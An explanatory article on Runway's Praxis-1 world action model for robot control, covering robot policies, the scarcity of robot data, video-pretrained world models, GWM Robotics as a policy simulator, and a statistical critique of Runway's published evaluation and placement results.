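# Runway's move from video generation into robotics with Praxis-1

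## What a robot control model is and what it learns from

Praxis-1 is an AI model that controls robots. Runway, a New York company best known for AI video generation, announced it on 30 September 2026. On 11 November it released the model's weights, the numbers learned during training, for anyone to download, run and adapt.

Runway moved from video generation into robotics because robot developers have very little of the data that control models usually learn from, while there is an enormous amount of video.

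### From an instruction to a movement

Roboticists call a model that controls a robot a policy. Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) shows one carrying out the order "Pick up the tennis ball and put it in the box." The policy takes in the text of the order, the current camera images and the robot's own state (proprioception), such as the angle of each joint and how far the gripper is open. It outputs numbers, which may be target angles for the joints, small displacements of the hand, or a command to close the gripper, depending on the robot. OpenVLA, an open policy from 2024, produces seven numbers per step. The motors have to follow a long series of these numbers to grasp the ball, since no single number represents the whole action.

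Most current policies predict a short run of actions, called an action chunk, in one pass. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes DreamZero, an NVIDIA policy whose chunks hold 48 steps at 30 steps a second, or 1.6 seconds of movement. For the tennis ball, the first chunk might move the arm across the table. The policy then receives new camera images and joint angles and predicts another chunk, which might lower the gripper around the ball. Further chunks lift the ball, carry it over and release it. If somebody nudges the ball in the meantime, the next images show its new position and the policy can aim the next chunk there. Runway's *Policy Model*, a page for an earlier product, shows this loop in a few lines of code: capture a frame, read the robot's state, request actions, execute them and repeat.

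The loop only works if the computer can compute chunks as fast as the arm carries them out. Before optimisation, DreamZero took about 5.7 seconds on a single graphics processor to compute one chunk, more than three times as long as the chunk lasts, so the arm would have stood still most of the time. The NVIDIA team cut this to about 0.15 seconds with faster hardware and many optimisations, and had the arm carry out the current chunk while the computer worked on the next.

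Hong and Ren (2026), in *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation*, give the exact definition. At step *t* the policy π receives everything so far, that is, all observations *o* and actions *a* up to the present one, plus the task *c*. It returns a probability distribution over possible actions, from which the robot draws its next one:

*aₜ ~ π( · | o₀, a₀, …, oₜ, c )*

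The action then changes the scene, and the changed scene is the next input. This makes control harder than it looks from the formula. A policy can reproduce recorded demonstrations very well and still fail, because one small error puts the arm in a position that no demonstration covered, and the next error starts from there. Hong and Ren also argue that fitting a fixed dataset isn't enough, since the policy must do well in the situations its own actions create.

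### Why robot data is scarce

The usual way to train a policy is imitation. A person steers the robot remotely through a task (teleoperation) while a computer records the images, the robot's state and the commands. The work is slow and dull. *超70所“学校”，还教不会端盘子？* (2026), an article in the news magazine 中国新闻周刊, describes a trainer in eastern China who guides a robot arm as it picks up a light blue plate and sets it on a white tray, more than a hundred times a day. Her site has collected 30,000 to 40,000 recordings of this sorting task. The standard at a large centre in Beijing has risen this year. An operator who missed the object could previously try again, but now a slight hesitation or tremor spoils the whole recording.

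DROID, a public dataset that many laboratories use to train and compare policies, contains 76,000 successful demonstrations, or 350 hours, from 564 scenes in 52 buildings (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024). Another 16,000 attempts failed. Collecting the data took 50 people at 13 institutions 12 months. The successful demonstrations average about 17 seconds each and amount to seven hours of recording per person, though presumably few of the collectors worked on it full time. Much of the effort went into tasks other than recording. The collectors wheeled the robot to a new place, set up and calibrated the cameras, listed the possible tasks, steered the arm with virtual reality controllers, and moved on after about 20 minutes of usable data.

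All of this describes one embodiment, meaning a particular robot body with its joints, gripper and cameras. The DROID teams all used the same arm, a Franka Panda with seven joints. A list of angles for those joints would not work as commands for a two-armed humanoid. Pooling recordings from different robots helps somewhat, but NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs*, a post that promotes the company's own models, acknowledges that each new embodiment still needs its own training run.

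Developers of language models didn't have this problem, because people had already written the text. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley, put the best-known estimate of the difference in the title of *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025). The words and images used to train a large vision-language model, converted into time at commonly accepted rates, come to roughly 100,000 years. DROID's 350 hours are about two weeks. The comparison is loose, since an hour of text and an hour of arm movement don't teach a model the same amount, but a large gap would remain at any plausible conversion rate.

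DROID is no longer large, either. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*, a survey of the field by one of the company's researchers, mentions a policy that learned from 16,000 hours of robot data and a company, Generalist AI, that has 500,000 hours from devices people wear on the job. Almost nobody outside well-funded companies has access to a collection like Generalist AI's. Nobody knows how much data would be enough. In *具身智能的数据墙*, the Chinese trade journalist 钟 (2026) reports an industry estimate that a general-purpose robot needs around 100 billion hours of real interaction and that the whole industry has gathered about 500,000. He gives no method for either figure, so they are better evidence of the industry's mood than of how much data a robot needs.

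### Starting from images and text

If demonstrations are too few, a developer can start with a model already trained on more plentiful data. This first, large-scale training stage is called pretraining. For several years the standard choice was a model pretrained on images and text, which can describe a photograph or answer questions about it. When such a model is extended to output robot actions, it is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA.

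OpenVLA uses a language model, Llama 2, to control a robot arm. Two image encoders divide the camera picture into 256 patches and turn each into a list of numbers. A small network converts these lists into the format Llama 2 uses to represent words. Llama 2 then predicts seven "action tokens" one after another, the same way it predicts the next words of a sentence, and a fixed decoding step turns them into the seven numbers that drive the arm.

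Pretraining mostly teaches such a model what things are. Ye and colleagues cite a VLA that could follow an order to move a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift. It recognized her face because of its pretraining and had learned the movement from robot data. But a VLA fails to untie a shoelace if nobody demonstrated that skill. *mimic-video* (2025), a paper on a rival design, attributes this to the pretraining material. Still images with captions contain little about how things move, so the model must learn the physics of pushing, slipping and folding from robot recordings alone, which are scarce.

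### Starting from video

A world model predicts how a scene will change, often as video. Given a picture of a table and a description of an action, it generates the frames that follow. It can't move a robot by itself, because it outputs predictions rather than motor commands.

A world action model, or WAM, is a policy built on such a model. It predicts both what the cameras will show and what the robot should do. Praxis-1 is of this type, and so is DreamZero, whose makers split the problem into two factors:

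*p(future video, actions | past video, instruction, state) = p(future video | past video, instruction, state) × p(actions | past and future video, state)*

The first factor is ordinary video prediction, such as predicting what it will look like when the ball goes into the box. The second, called inverse dynamics, is working out which commands would take the gripper from where it is now to around the ball a second later. The hope is that inverse dynamics is much easier than going straight from words to motor commands, and that pretraining has already taught the model much of the video prediction. Some WAMs use a separate network for each factor. DreamZero trains one network on both together, and after every chunk it replaces its predicted frames with real ones from the cameras so that errors in the predicted video don't accumulate. A few designs use only the video model's internal representations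 and generate no video while the robot is running.

The underlying video models mostly work by diffusion. In training, a computer compresses a real clip and blends it with random noise. DreamZero uses a weighted average, *t* parts clip to 1 − *t* parts noise, with *t* between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the clip. To make a new video, the computer starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, moving a little closer to a clean picture each time, while a text description steers the result. DreamZero generates its actions in the same way and at the same time, as another set of numbers that begins as noise. It originally needed 16 of these steps per chunk, which was a large part of why it was so slow.

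Learning to restore noisy video may teach a network something about handling objects. To restore a clip of a hand lifting a cup, the network has to make the cup rise with the hand. It also has to make a dropped ball fall and a towel crease where the fingers pinch it. Much ordinary video shows people doing things to objects, usually with words attached, so a video model may learn some connection between "put the ball in the box" and the changes that phrase describes before it receives any robot data. NVIDIA's survey calls this a hypothesis that still lacks clean matched comparisons.

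He also ran a small test of it, giving Google's video model Veo 3.1 one frame of a robot arm near a toaster and asking for a video in which the arm pushes down the lever and then picks up an orange. The motion was smooth and the order of events was right. But the lever never went fully down, the arm seemed at moments to be pulling it up, and the two-fingered gripper turned into a hand with four fingers. Video pretraining seems to give a robot model a decent idea of how a task should look, but not an accurate idea of the robot doing it.

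The best evidence that the idea carries over to real robots comes from Ye and colleagues. They trained DreamZero and two leading VLAs on the same set of about 500 hours of teleoperation from a two-armed robot, then tested them in unfamiliar places with unfamiliar objects. DreamZero completed an average of 62.2% of the steps on types of task found in the training data, compared with 27.4% for the better VLA, even though the VLAs had already been trained on thousands of hours of other robot data. On ten tasks absent from the training data, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, the figures were 39.5% and 16.3%. These scores measure partial progress over 80 attempts per model in each group, and the team was testing its own design. On a single Franka arm, where the team also counted finished tasks, DreamZero completed 22.5% of the unfamiliar tasks and the better VLA 12.5%, so DreamZero did better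 but still failed most of the time.

WAMs also take longer to run. A WAM that generates video needs 590 to 800 milliseconds per chunk, against about 190 for π0.5, a strong VLA, according to figures from another team's paper cited in NVIDIA's survey. Opinion differs within NVIDIA. *Beyond VLAs* repeats the slogan that VLAs are dead, but according to the survey, there is no winner so far and hybrids are likely. The evidence seems to support the survey's view better.

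### What video leaves out

A video of someone putting a tennis ball in a box contains no motor commands, because a human hand has none to record. This is the largest omission in such videos, and it is why every WAM still needs some robot data to learn which numerical commands produce the motion shown on a particular robot arm.

Video also doesn't record force or touch. The camera shows fingers closing on the ball but not how hard they press, and a grip that suits a tennis ball would crush a ripe tomato. 钟 calls this the main defect of internet video as training material, though such video is cheap and abundant. The Chinese teleoperation sites record force feedback alongside video and joint angles. Ye and colleagues suggest that later WAMs could predict touch and force as well as images, but DreamZero predicts only video and actions.

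Another risk of relying on predicted video is that the robot can act on a mistake that looks plausible. Most of DreamZero's failures began in the video, when the model predicted the wrong thing and the arm followed the prediction. Ye and colleagues take this as good news, since a better video model should then give a better robot.

### Fine-tuning, LoRA and open weights

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset, which in robotics is usually demonstrations from one robot or of one task. The amount of data varies. Ye and colleagues adapted DreamZero to a new two-armed robot with 30 minutes of recordings, but used 12 to 40 hours of demonstrations for each of three tasks, including folding shirts and clearing tables.

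Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model, which takes a lot of memory when there are billions of them. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, uses less memory because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices whose product it adds to them. For a layer with a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, nearly 17 million in all, LoRA might train only one matrix of 4,096 by 16 and another of 16 by 4,096, about 131,000 numbers in total. It can reduce quality, though. Ye and colleagues got worse results when they tried LoRA to turn a video model into DreamZero. Adapting a finished policy to a slightly different arm is a smaller change, however, and may well be easier.

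All this requires the developer to have the model's weights. Many AI companies keep theirs on their own servers and sell access, but anyone can download, run and adapt a model with open weights. Starting from such a model saves considerable computation in robotics. NVIDIA's survey estimates, very roughly, that training a video model of DreamZero's size and then turning it into a policy takes 51 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, of which the second stage takes only about 9 × 10²¹. DreamZero's developers skipped the first stage because they could start from Wan, an open video model.

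According to Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026), the November release consists of the model's weights and the code for running and fine-tuning it, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. A robot maker can therefore run Praxis-1 on its own machines and retrain it on its own demonstrations, by full fine-tuning or LoRA, but it cannot inspect the video the model first learned from, which was not released.

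## From video generation to simulating robots, 2018 to September 2026

The video model behind Praxis-1 came from a company that sold tools to film-makers. Cristóbal Valenzuela, Alejandro Matamala and Anastasis Germanidis met at New York University's Tisch School of the Arts and founded Runway in 2018, at first to help people make art with AI. Albergotti (2025), in *The new Hollywood*, counts its models among the first to generate synthetic video for feature films, such as *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. By early 2024 studios were using Runway's editing tools, and investors including Google and NVIDIA had put in $141 million in 2023, according to Fortune (2024). The company was valued at $1.5 billion, but it had a new and much larger competitor in OpenAI, whose video model Sora had just appeared.

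Runway released Gen-1, which restyled existing footage, in February 2023, and Gen-2, which made short clips from text or images, that June. Gen-3 Alpha came a year later with better motion. Gen-4, released in March 2025, could keep a character or object looking the same across scenes. Gen-4.5 followed on 1 December 2025 and topped a text-to-video ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis with 1,247 Elo points, a score based on head-to-head comparisons between models.

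Runway built its first robot simulator on Gen-4.5. The company's Gen-4.5 announcement (2025) describes faults that are common in video models. Effects sometimes come before their causes, so a door may open before anyone presses the handle. A cup may vanish after something passes in front of it. Actions also succeed too often, which Runway calls "success bias". For example, a badly aimed kick still scores a goal. Someone making an advertisement can generate the clip again, but the faults are much more serious in a simulator meant to show whether a robot would drop a cup, as Runway acknowledged in the announcement.

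### The turn towards simulation

On 11 December 2023 Runway began a long-term research programme on what it called general world models. Existing world models covered narrow settings, such as video games and driving. In *Introducing General World Models*, Germanidis (2023) wanted models that could simulate the wide range of situations people meet in the real world, though he didn't mention robots. He argued that Gen-2 was already a very early and limited version, because it had to learn something about physics and motion to produce realistic clips. It still struggled with complicated camera or object movement. A general world model would also have to keep a consistent map of a place, allow movement and interaction within it, and model how people behave.

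By the summer of 2025, Germanidis and Valenzuela were regularly talking about world simulation. In *Runway's AI transformed films* (Garfinkle, 2025), Germanidis described it as a principle that could apply to biology, physics and robotics as well as to stories. Valenzuela thought AI labs had concentrated too much on simulating the human mind, and that simulating how the world works was a better long-term approach. It was unclear how any of this would become a product, which Valenzuela defended as normal for creative work. The product Runway was about to launch that week was a game made of text and images.

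Later that month, The Information's *Runway, Luma Target Sales to Robotics Companies* (2025) reported that Runway and its competitor Luma AI were in talks with robotics and self-driving companies. Germanidis expected real-time video generation for robots and games to eventually bring in far more money than generating footage for studios. In August he told Albergotti that robotics companies had become a new kind of customer and wanted realistic depictions of the world in which to train their machines. He called simulation "the big bottleneck" in robotics and self-driving. In one of Runway's physics checks, he said, the model generates a video of a ball hanging from a ceiling, and the researchers compare its path with a real ball's.

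Neither article names a robotics customer, so it's hard to tell how much of this business existed in 2025. By February 2026 Runway could name two partners, NVIDIA and Berkshire Grey, which makes warehouse robots. It also had a robotics team, and four of its members co-wrote a study that month.

### GWM-1

Runway announced GWM-1, its first family of general world models, exactly two years after the programme began. *Coherent, Interactive Worlds*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that GWM-1 uses diffusion to generate one frame at a time from the earlier frames and the latest control input, which might be a camera movement, audio or a robot command. Changing the input therefore changes the next frame. An ordinary diffusion model removes the noise from all the frames of a clip together, so users can't intervene halfway through.

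Every generated frame becomes part of the input for later frames, so a small mistake can grow. DreamZero can correct such mistakes with real camera frames, which a simulator doesn't have.

Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) describes three versions of the model, each built on Gen-4.5 and trained separately. Runway hoped to merge them later. GWM Worlds turns a still scene into a place users can explore, and keeps what is behind them in place. GWM Avatars generates talking characters whose lips and expressions follow an audio track. GWM Robotics predicts what a robot's cameras would show. The models could produce up to two minutes of video at 24 frames a second, but Runway disclosed neither their size nor their training data, and published no performance figures at launch. Runway also had plenty of competition, and The Decoder's *Runway unveils first "General World Model" alongside major Gen-4.5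 upgrades* mentions Google DeepMind, Fei-Fei Li's World Labs and a new company from the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

### How GWM Robotics simulates a robot

A policy turns images into actions, and GWM Robotics turns actions into images. Given all the frames *o* up to the present and all the robot's actions *a*, it generates the next frame:

*oₜ₊₁ ~ p( · | o₀, …, oₜ, a₀, …, aₜ )*

An ordinary video model responds to a description such as "the arm picks up the cup". GWM Robotics has to respond to the robot's numerical commands, including those that would make the arm miss. Runway therefore trained it further on robot data so that it could connect the commands with the movements they cause. A developer can run the model twice from the same picture with different commands and compare the results, which Runway calls counterfactual generation.

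To test a policy, a developer connects the two models in a loop. The developer supplies a starting image and an instruction, and the policy returns its first actions. GWM Robotics generates the frames that would follow from those actions. The policy receives the frames as if they came from real cameras and chooses its next actions, and the loop repeats until the attempt ends. A person then watches the video and judges how far the robot got. Each simulated attempt is called a rollout. Since no physical robot moves, nothing can break. The next policy can also start from exactly the same scene, which is hard to arrange with real objects.

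Others had used this method before Runway. *WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) ran policies inside a video model that responds to actions, and used a vision-language model instead of people to judge the results. The humanoid robot maker 1X had also reported a high correlation between tests in its world model and tests on real robots.

GWM Robotics can also make training data by changing the objects, lighting or room in a recorded demonstration. If the model replaces a tennis ball with a lemon of about the same size in the same place, the recorded commands should still fit the new pictures, giving the developer a second demonstration. If the model moves the lemon slightly, the commands no longer fit, and a policy trained on this data learns to grasp in the wrong place. Runway expected such data to make policies more robust, but gave no measurements of the effect when it launched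 the model.

The third use is closest to Praxis-1. Runway offered the network inside GWM Robotics as a backbone, meaning a pretrained base on which developers could build their own policies.

By May 2026 Runway had turned these uses into products. It would fine-tune a policy model for a customer's hardware, surroundings and tasks. Customers who wanted to build a policy themselves could instead pay to license GWM-1 as the backbone and run it on their own computers, whereas Runway released Praxis-1's weights for free that November. For evaluation, customers sent in camera images and sequences of actions and received simulated rollouts, which they could check for failures before using a robot. Runway also offered a product that altered existing recordings to produce more training data.

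### The test against real robots

Runway published its main evidence for the evaluation product on 27 February 2026. In *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models*, Chen, Leavitt and colleagues (2026) compared how eight policies performed in GWM Robotics and on real robots. All eight were vision-language-action models controlling a Franka Panda, the arm used for DROID.

The real-robot results came from RoboArena, a benchmark in which evaluators in different places test policies on real arms. They run two policies on the same task, compare them, and give each a progress score, so a robot that picks up a cube but fails to put it in the bowl gets partial credit. In the experiments in *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators also scored the other five policies then in the pool on each task.

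Chen and colleagues started each simulation from the same initial conditions as a real trial and let the policy respond to the generated video. The tasks included putting a red cube in a green bowl and moving a water bottle off a chair, though the study doesn't give the total number of tasks. There were 1,450 rollouts, or about 180 per policy. Around ten human graders independently rated the robot's progress in each rollout, producing more than 16,000 ratings in total.

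The team then compared each policy's average score in simulation with its average in reality, using two measures. The first is the Pearson correlation. If *Rᵢ* is policy *i*'s real score, *Sᵢ* its simulated score, and a bar marks an average over all the policies, then

*r = Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √( Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ (Sᵢ − S̄)² )*

The Pearson correlation equals 1 when the pairs of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, and is around 0 when they have no linear relationship. Runway's result was 0.95.

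The second measure, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), concerns the order of the policies. For each policy, one finds all the others that the simulator put on the wrong side of it and takes the largest real difference in score among them. MMRV is the average of these differences over all *N* policies:

*MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × [1 if i and j are in the wrong order, otherwise 0]*

A perfect ranking gives 0, and Runway's result was 0.033. The simulator correctly ranked the best policy, a version of π0.5, and the worst. Some of the other six were out of order, but only where their real scores were close.

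Chen and colleagues take an MMRV of 0.033 to mean that the worst ranking error between any two policies is negligible. This is a little too strong, because MMRV is an average. With eight policies and scores between 0 and 1, one swapped pair could differ by as much as 13 percentage points and still give an MMRV of 0.033. The real errors were probably smaller, because the swapped policies were similar.

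### The comparison with 3D reconstruction

Runway compared GWM Robotics with PolaRiS, which simulates a real place by reconstructing it in 3D. As Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *PolaRiS*, a user films the scene for two to five minutes, with a printed board in view to set the scale, and films the robot separately. Software converts each video into many small, flat, coloured discs that look like the original from any angle (a technique called Gaussian splatting). It also extracts solid surfaces from the discs and loads them into a physics simulator, which calculates what happens when things touch. Another AI model makes 3D objects from photographs, and the user arranges them in the scene. Filming takes 5 to 10 minutes and reconstruction usually takes less than 30. That is little work for one scene but adds up over hundreds, whereas GWM Robotics needs only the starting images.

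Scores from PolaRiS correlated with RoboArena's at 0.98. For the types of policy that appear in both studies, Runway reports 0.986 and a perfect ranking, and says that its model outperforms PolaRiS. A difference of 0.006 across so few policies is too small to support that claim. The tests also differed somewhat, because Runway's simulations began from images of the real trials, while the PolaRiS team built and scanned its own scenes. GWM Robotics seems to have done about as well as PolaRiS with less preparation, which would still be useful.

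Jain and colleagues were sceptical of the approach because, in their experiments, the available open video models couldn't reliably reproduce physical contact and so estimated the performance of policies poorly. Runway's results suggest that a better video model can overcome much of this, at least for ranking policies. Chen and colleagues also argue that traditional simulators have trouble with soft, deformable objects such as cloth, whereas a video model has at least been trained on many examples of them. They claim longer videos as another advantage. GWM Robotics can generate 30 seconds of video in real time, compared with 8 seconds for Google's Veo Robotics, and many tasks take longer than 8 seconds.

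### What a correlation leaves open

A simulator can rank policies perfectly and still give success rates that are far off. If three policies succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time in reality, and 60%, 70% and 80% of the time in the simulator, the points lie on a straight line and the order is the same, so the correlation is exactly 1 and MMRV is 0. A developer choosing among the three would still pick the right one. But a warehouse deciding whether the weakest was good enough to install would make an expensive mistake, because the simulator gives a 60% success rate to a policy that fails 80% of the time.

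One reason to expect errors in this direction is that GWM Robotics is a variant of Gen-4.5, whose videos show actions succeeding too often. *Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model* warns of the same problem in other world models, which can "self-correct" a failure into an apparent success. For example, the gripper might close beside the cube, but the video might still show the cube rising with it. If this helped all the policies equally, their ranking would stay the same, but every score would be too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested ranking, not the prediction of success rates, which they say they are working on.

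The correlation is also based on only eight policies. If they are treated as a random sample, the standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.74 to 0.99, and collecting more ratings of the same eight would hardly narrow it. A high correlation is also easier to get when the policies vary widely in ability. The simulator made its mistakes among similar policies, and a robotics team often has to choose between two slightly different versions of one policy. Runway suggests that teams rank candidates in simulation and then test the best few on hardware, which seems sensible because it uses the simulator mainly to discard the bad ones.

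All of the evidence comes from tabletop tasks with one type of arm. Chen and colleagues trained the model on several types of robot but left testing on the others for later. In the Praxis-1 announcement that September, Runway wrote that simulation in its world model "predicts real-world results with 0.95 correlation", a broader claim than the study tested.

### Money, partners and a team in Paris

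Two weeks before the study came out, Runway raised $315 million. Valenzuela (2026), in *New Funding to Scale World Simulation*, names General Atlantic as the lead investor, with NVIDIA, AMD Ventures and Adobe Ventures among the others. The money was for pretraining the next generation of world models and bringing them to "new products and industries", a phrase that could include robotics but commits no specific sum to it. SiliconANGLE's *World model startup Runway closes $315M funding round* (2026) relays a report from a single unnamed source that the company was worth $5.3 billion, up from a little over $3 billion the previous April.

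Runway developed Gen-4.5 entirely on processors from NVIDIA, one of its investors, and the training data for GWM Robotics included NVIDIA robotics datasets. In January 2026 Runway moved Gen-4.5 to NVIDIA's new Rubin hardware in one day and presented GWM-1, including its use in training robots, as the kind of workload the hardware was meant for.

Runway and NVIDIA became closer on 1 June, when NVIDIA and a group of AI laboratories started the Cosmos Coalition to build and share open world models for robots and other physical machines. Runway's *Introducing the Cosmos Coalition* (2026) describes the company as a founding member and the coalition's first project as a base model that Runway and NVIDIA would develop together. Germanidis, by then co-chief executive, said that building in the open, with shared infrastructure and contributions from outside researchers, was the way to make faster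 progress.

Robotics was still only part of Runway's research. According to Runway's *Our Research*, in the first days of September it published Solaris, a model that generates a working software interface frame by frame as the user moves the mouse, and GWM Worlds 2, which added sound to its explorable scenes. On 8 September, Runway announced that the team from Kinetix, a six-year-old Paris laboratory, was joining its Paris office to work on world models for robotics. Kinetix had specialised in 3D human motion and in generating video with realistic body movement, which is relevant to Runway because it wants robots to learn from videos of people. Germanidis said that Runway had spent years teaching models to understand and simulate the world, and that the next step was to teach them to act in it. Runway announced Praxis-1 on 30 September.

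## The announcement of 30 September 2026 and the case for web video

Runway introduced Praxis-1 as its first open-weight world action model, but on 30 September only a few partner companies could use it. Runway planned to release it "in the coming months" and invited other robotics developers to apply for early access. It promised a general-purpose policy that works "across any embodiment or environment, no matter how complex". That seems overstated, since Runway wrote in the same post that it was still testing the model on partners' robots to find and close gaps.

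The post was short and consisted mostly of video clips. Runway did not disclose the model's size, architecture, amount of training data, action format or licence. It published no technical paper and gave no success rate for any task. Runway called the model "open-weight", but had not yet released the weights. In *Runway Praxis-1*, a careful reading of the announcement on the Korean PyTorch forum, 박정환 (2026) found no Praxis-1 files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as late as 29 October. Runway released the weights on 11 November, six weeks after the announcement, and disclosed the size, the licence and a benchmark score at the same time.

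### From scarce robot data to plentiful video

Runway's argument starts from the shortage of robot data. The company sees "no practical path" to collecting enough for homes or self-driving cars, where unusual cases are common. A household robot may meet a glass stuck inside another glass, or a cat on the counter, and nobody can record demonstrations of every such case. *DreamDojo*, which describes a robot world model pretrained on 44,000 hours of first-person video of people, shares the premise and adds that existing robot datasets cover only a narrow range of objects and places.

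People upload more footage of everyday life each day than any laboratory could record by teleoperation. Runway argues that pretraining on such footage gives a policy an "enormous head start" over one trained on robot actions alone. It compares this to language models, which now cope with situations unlike those in their training data. If the comparison holds, the amount of general video a policy can learn from will limit how good it can be. Kamil Sindi, Runway's chief technology officer, made the same point in an interview with The Robot Report, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Runway présente Praxis-1, un modèle du monde et d'action pour la robotique* (2026), an automated summary of the published interview.

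The last step needs more support than the others. Someone who has watched a thousand hours of tennis knows what a good serve looks like, but another thousand hours won't help much if they have never held a racket. Similarly, video could be very useful to a robot while a shortage of robot data still limits what it can do. Web video would ease that limit only if a policy kept improving with more video while the amount of robot data stayed the same. Web video would also have to be nearly as useful as video of robots, since otherwise developers would still need robot video, which is expensive.

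Runway also claims that video is "becoming infinite" because generated footage is approaching the quality of real footage. This seems the weakest part of the case. A generated clip can only reflect what its generator has learned, including its mistakes, and Runway had reported that Gen-4.5 made actions succeed too often. A policy trained on such clips might learn that a badly aimed grasp works. Runway also cites the 0.95 correlation from Chen and colleagues here, but that result concerns testing policies in a simulator and doesn't show that policies learn well from video.

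### The placement experiment

The announcement contained one quantitative experiment. Runway pretrained one series of models on web video and another on video of teleoperated robots, using 10, 100 or 1,000 hours for each model. It then fine-tuned each model and measured the "final placement error", presumably the distance between where an object ended up and where it should have gone. At 1,000 hours, the average error was 16.1 cm with web video and 16.0 cm with robot video. Runway printed no numbers for the smaller amounts, but 박정환 estimated from the chart that the errors at 10 hours were about 18.2 cm with web video and 18.6 cm with robot video.

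Each average covers 93 "evaluation pairs", a term Runway doesn't explain. They could be attempts on a real robot, attempts in a simulator, or comparisons with recorded demonstrations. Runway also doesn't name the robot or the task, or say how much robot data it used in fine-tuning. The last omission matters a lot because, if every model received hundreds of hours of demonstrations in fine-tuning, the experiment would reveal little about how to manage without them. The chart's vertical axis is also faulty, with evenly spaced lines labelled 20, 18, 16 and 12 cm.

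Runway's heading for the chart is "Web video matches teleop robot video". The results are certainly close, but 93 tests can't establish that they are equal. The error bars extend one standard error either side of the average, about 1.1 cm for web video. (The standard error is the typical amount by which an average would vary if someone repeated the whole set of tests.) If robot video has a similar standard error and the two sets of tests are independent, then the standard error of the difference between them is

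*√(1.1² + 1.1²) ≈ 1.6 cm*

A 95% confidence interval is about twice that in each direction, so the data are compatible with web video being anywhere from 3 cm better to 3 cm worse. The gain from using a hundred times more video was smaller than 3 cm. Runway correctly notes that differences smaller than an error bar are not significant, but this doesn't show that there is no difference. With the same spread of results, Runway would need roughly 860 tests of each model to estimate the difference to within 1 cm. If "pairs" means that both models faced the same 93 situations, the uncertainty could be smaller, but readers can't tell unless Runway publishes the paired differences.

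Going by its labels, Runway's chart compares pretraining on two kinds of video, without the commands that teleoperation also records. Such a result would suggest that footage of people is about as good as footage of robots. It wouldn't show that footage of people can replace full robot demonstrations, which is the more interesting claim and the one that matters to a robot maker with a teleoperation budget.

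The experiment tests a principle on small amounts of data and does not test Praxis-1 itself. Runway labels both series "from scratch", which most naturally means that the models started with random weights and were trained only on the hours of video shown on the chart. Praxis-1, by contrast, builds on Runway's large-scale video pretraining. Runway hasn't said how much video that involved, but it was probably far more than 1,000 hours. For comparison, NVIDIA used 348 million videos to train Cosmos 3, its family of open world models. Praxis-1 could therefore be much more accurate than the models in the experiment.

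An error of 16 cm is large for placing things. A tennis ball is less than 7 cm across, and if a robot aimed for the middle of a box 30 cm wide and missed sideways by 16 cm, the ball would land outside. The error bars suggest that a few very bad placements among many good ones aren't the main reason for the high average. A standard error of 1.1 cm over 93 independent tests implies that individual errors had a standard deviation of about 11 cm. The average and spread would be roughly the same if three placements in four were 10 cm off and the fourth were 35 cm off. Even the better placements in that example would be too inaccurate for setting a table.

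### How fast the error fell

With web video the error fell by 2.1 cm between 10 and 1,000 hours. That is two tenfold increases, so the naive rate is about 1 cm per tenfold:

*error ≈ 18.2 − 1.05 × log₁₀(hours / 10)*

For robot video, the rate is about 1.3 cm. Taken literally, the formula gives an error of 13 cm after a million hours of web video, and a model would need about three trillion years of footage to reach 2 cm, a reasonable target for tidy placement.

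The line rests on only three points, so it is too uncertain to take literally in either direction. The fall of 2.1 cm for web video is only about 1.3 times its standard error and could be chance. The robot-video series also fell, by 2.6 cm, which makes it more likely that extra video helps but doesn't show how much. Allowing for noise, the same calculation gives a rate for web video anywhere from an improvement of 2.6 cm per tenfold increase to a slight worsening.

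The curve might also flatten if the fine-tuning data or the size of the model limited how far the error could fall, in which case more video would not help. Or it could drop steeply once the model had learned enough about grasping to stop fumbling the object. Experience with language models gives some reason to expect steady gains over a long range, but their developers measured this at many more points and usually made the models larger as they added data. The chart is consistent with Runway's claim that performance improves with more third-person video (video shot by an onlooker), but it falls well short of showing that video is now the bottleneck, as Runway also claims.

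The chart also has no point at zero hours. A policy fine-tuned on the same robot data without video pretraining would have been the obvious test of the "enormous head start".

### The demonstration clips

The clips are more impressive than the chart. In the first, a two-armed robot puts a tennis ball in a box and leaves a baseball on the table, so it has apparently told the two apart. In another, a robot on a mobile base approaches a shelf, takes a book and puts it away. Runway plays these clips at normal speed, so it at least avoids the common trick of speeding up footage of a slow robot.

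Four more clips show cases that Runway says defeat policies trained on demonstrations alone. In the first, the robot has to pick one target from many nearly identical objects. The second shows overlapping tableware, with some items partly hidden. The third involves ice and clear plastic, whose depth is hard to judge from camera images because they are transparent. The last involves cloth, which has no fixed place to grip and changes shape when the robot touches it. These are sensible choices, and video pretraining ought to help with cloth in particular.

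A clip of one success doesn't show how often the robot fails. If a policy succeeds one time in ten, a team that films 20 attempts has an 88% chance of recording at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰). Runway doesn't report how many attempts it made, or how much fine-tuning came before them. It also shows no rival policy attempting the same four tasks, so viewers can't check its claim that policies trained on demonstrations fail at them. Le Fil Robotique likewise notes the lack of success rates, cycle times and comparisons with existing policies.

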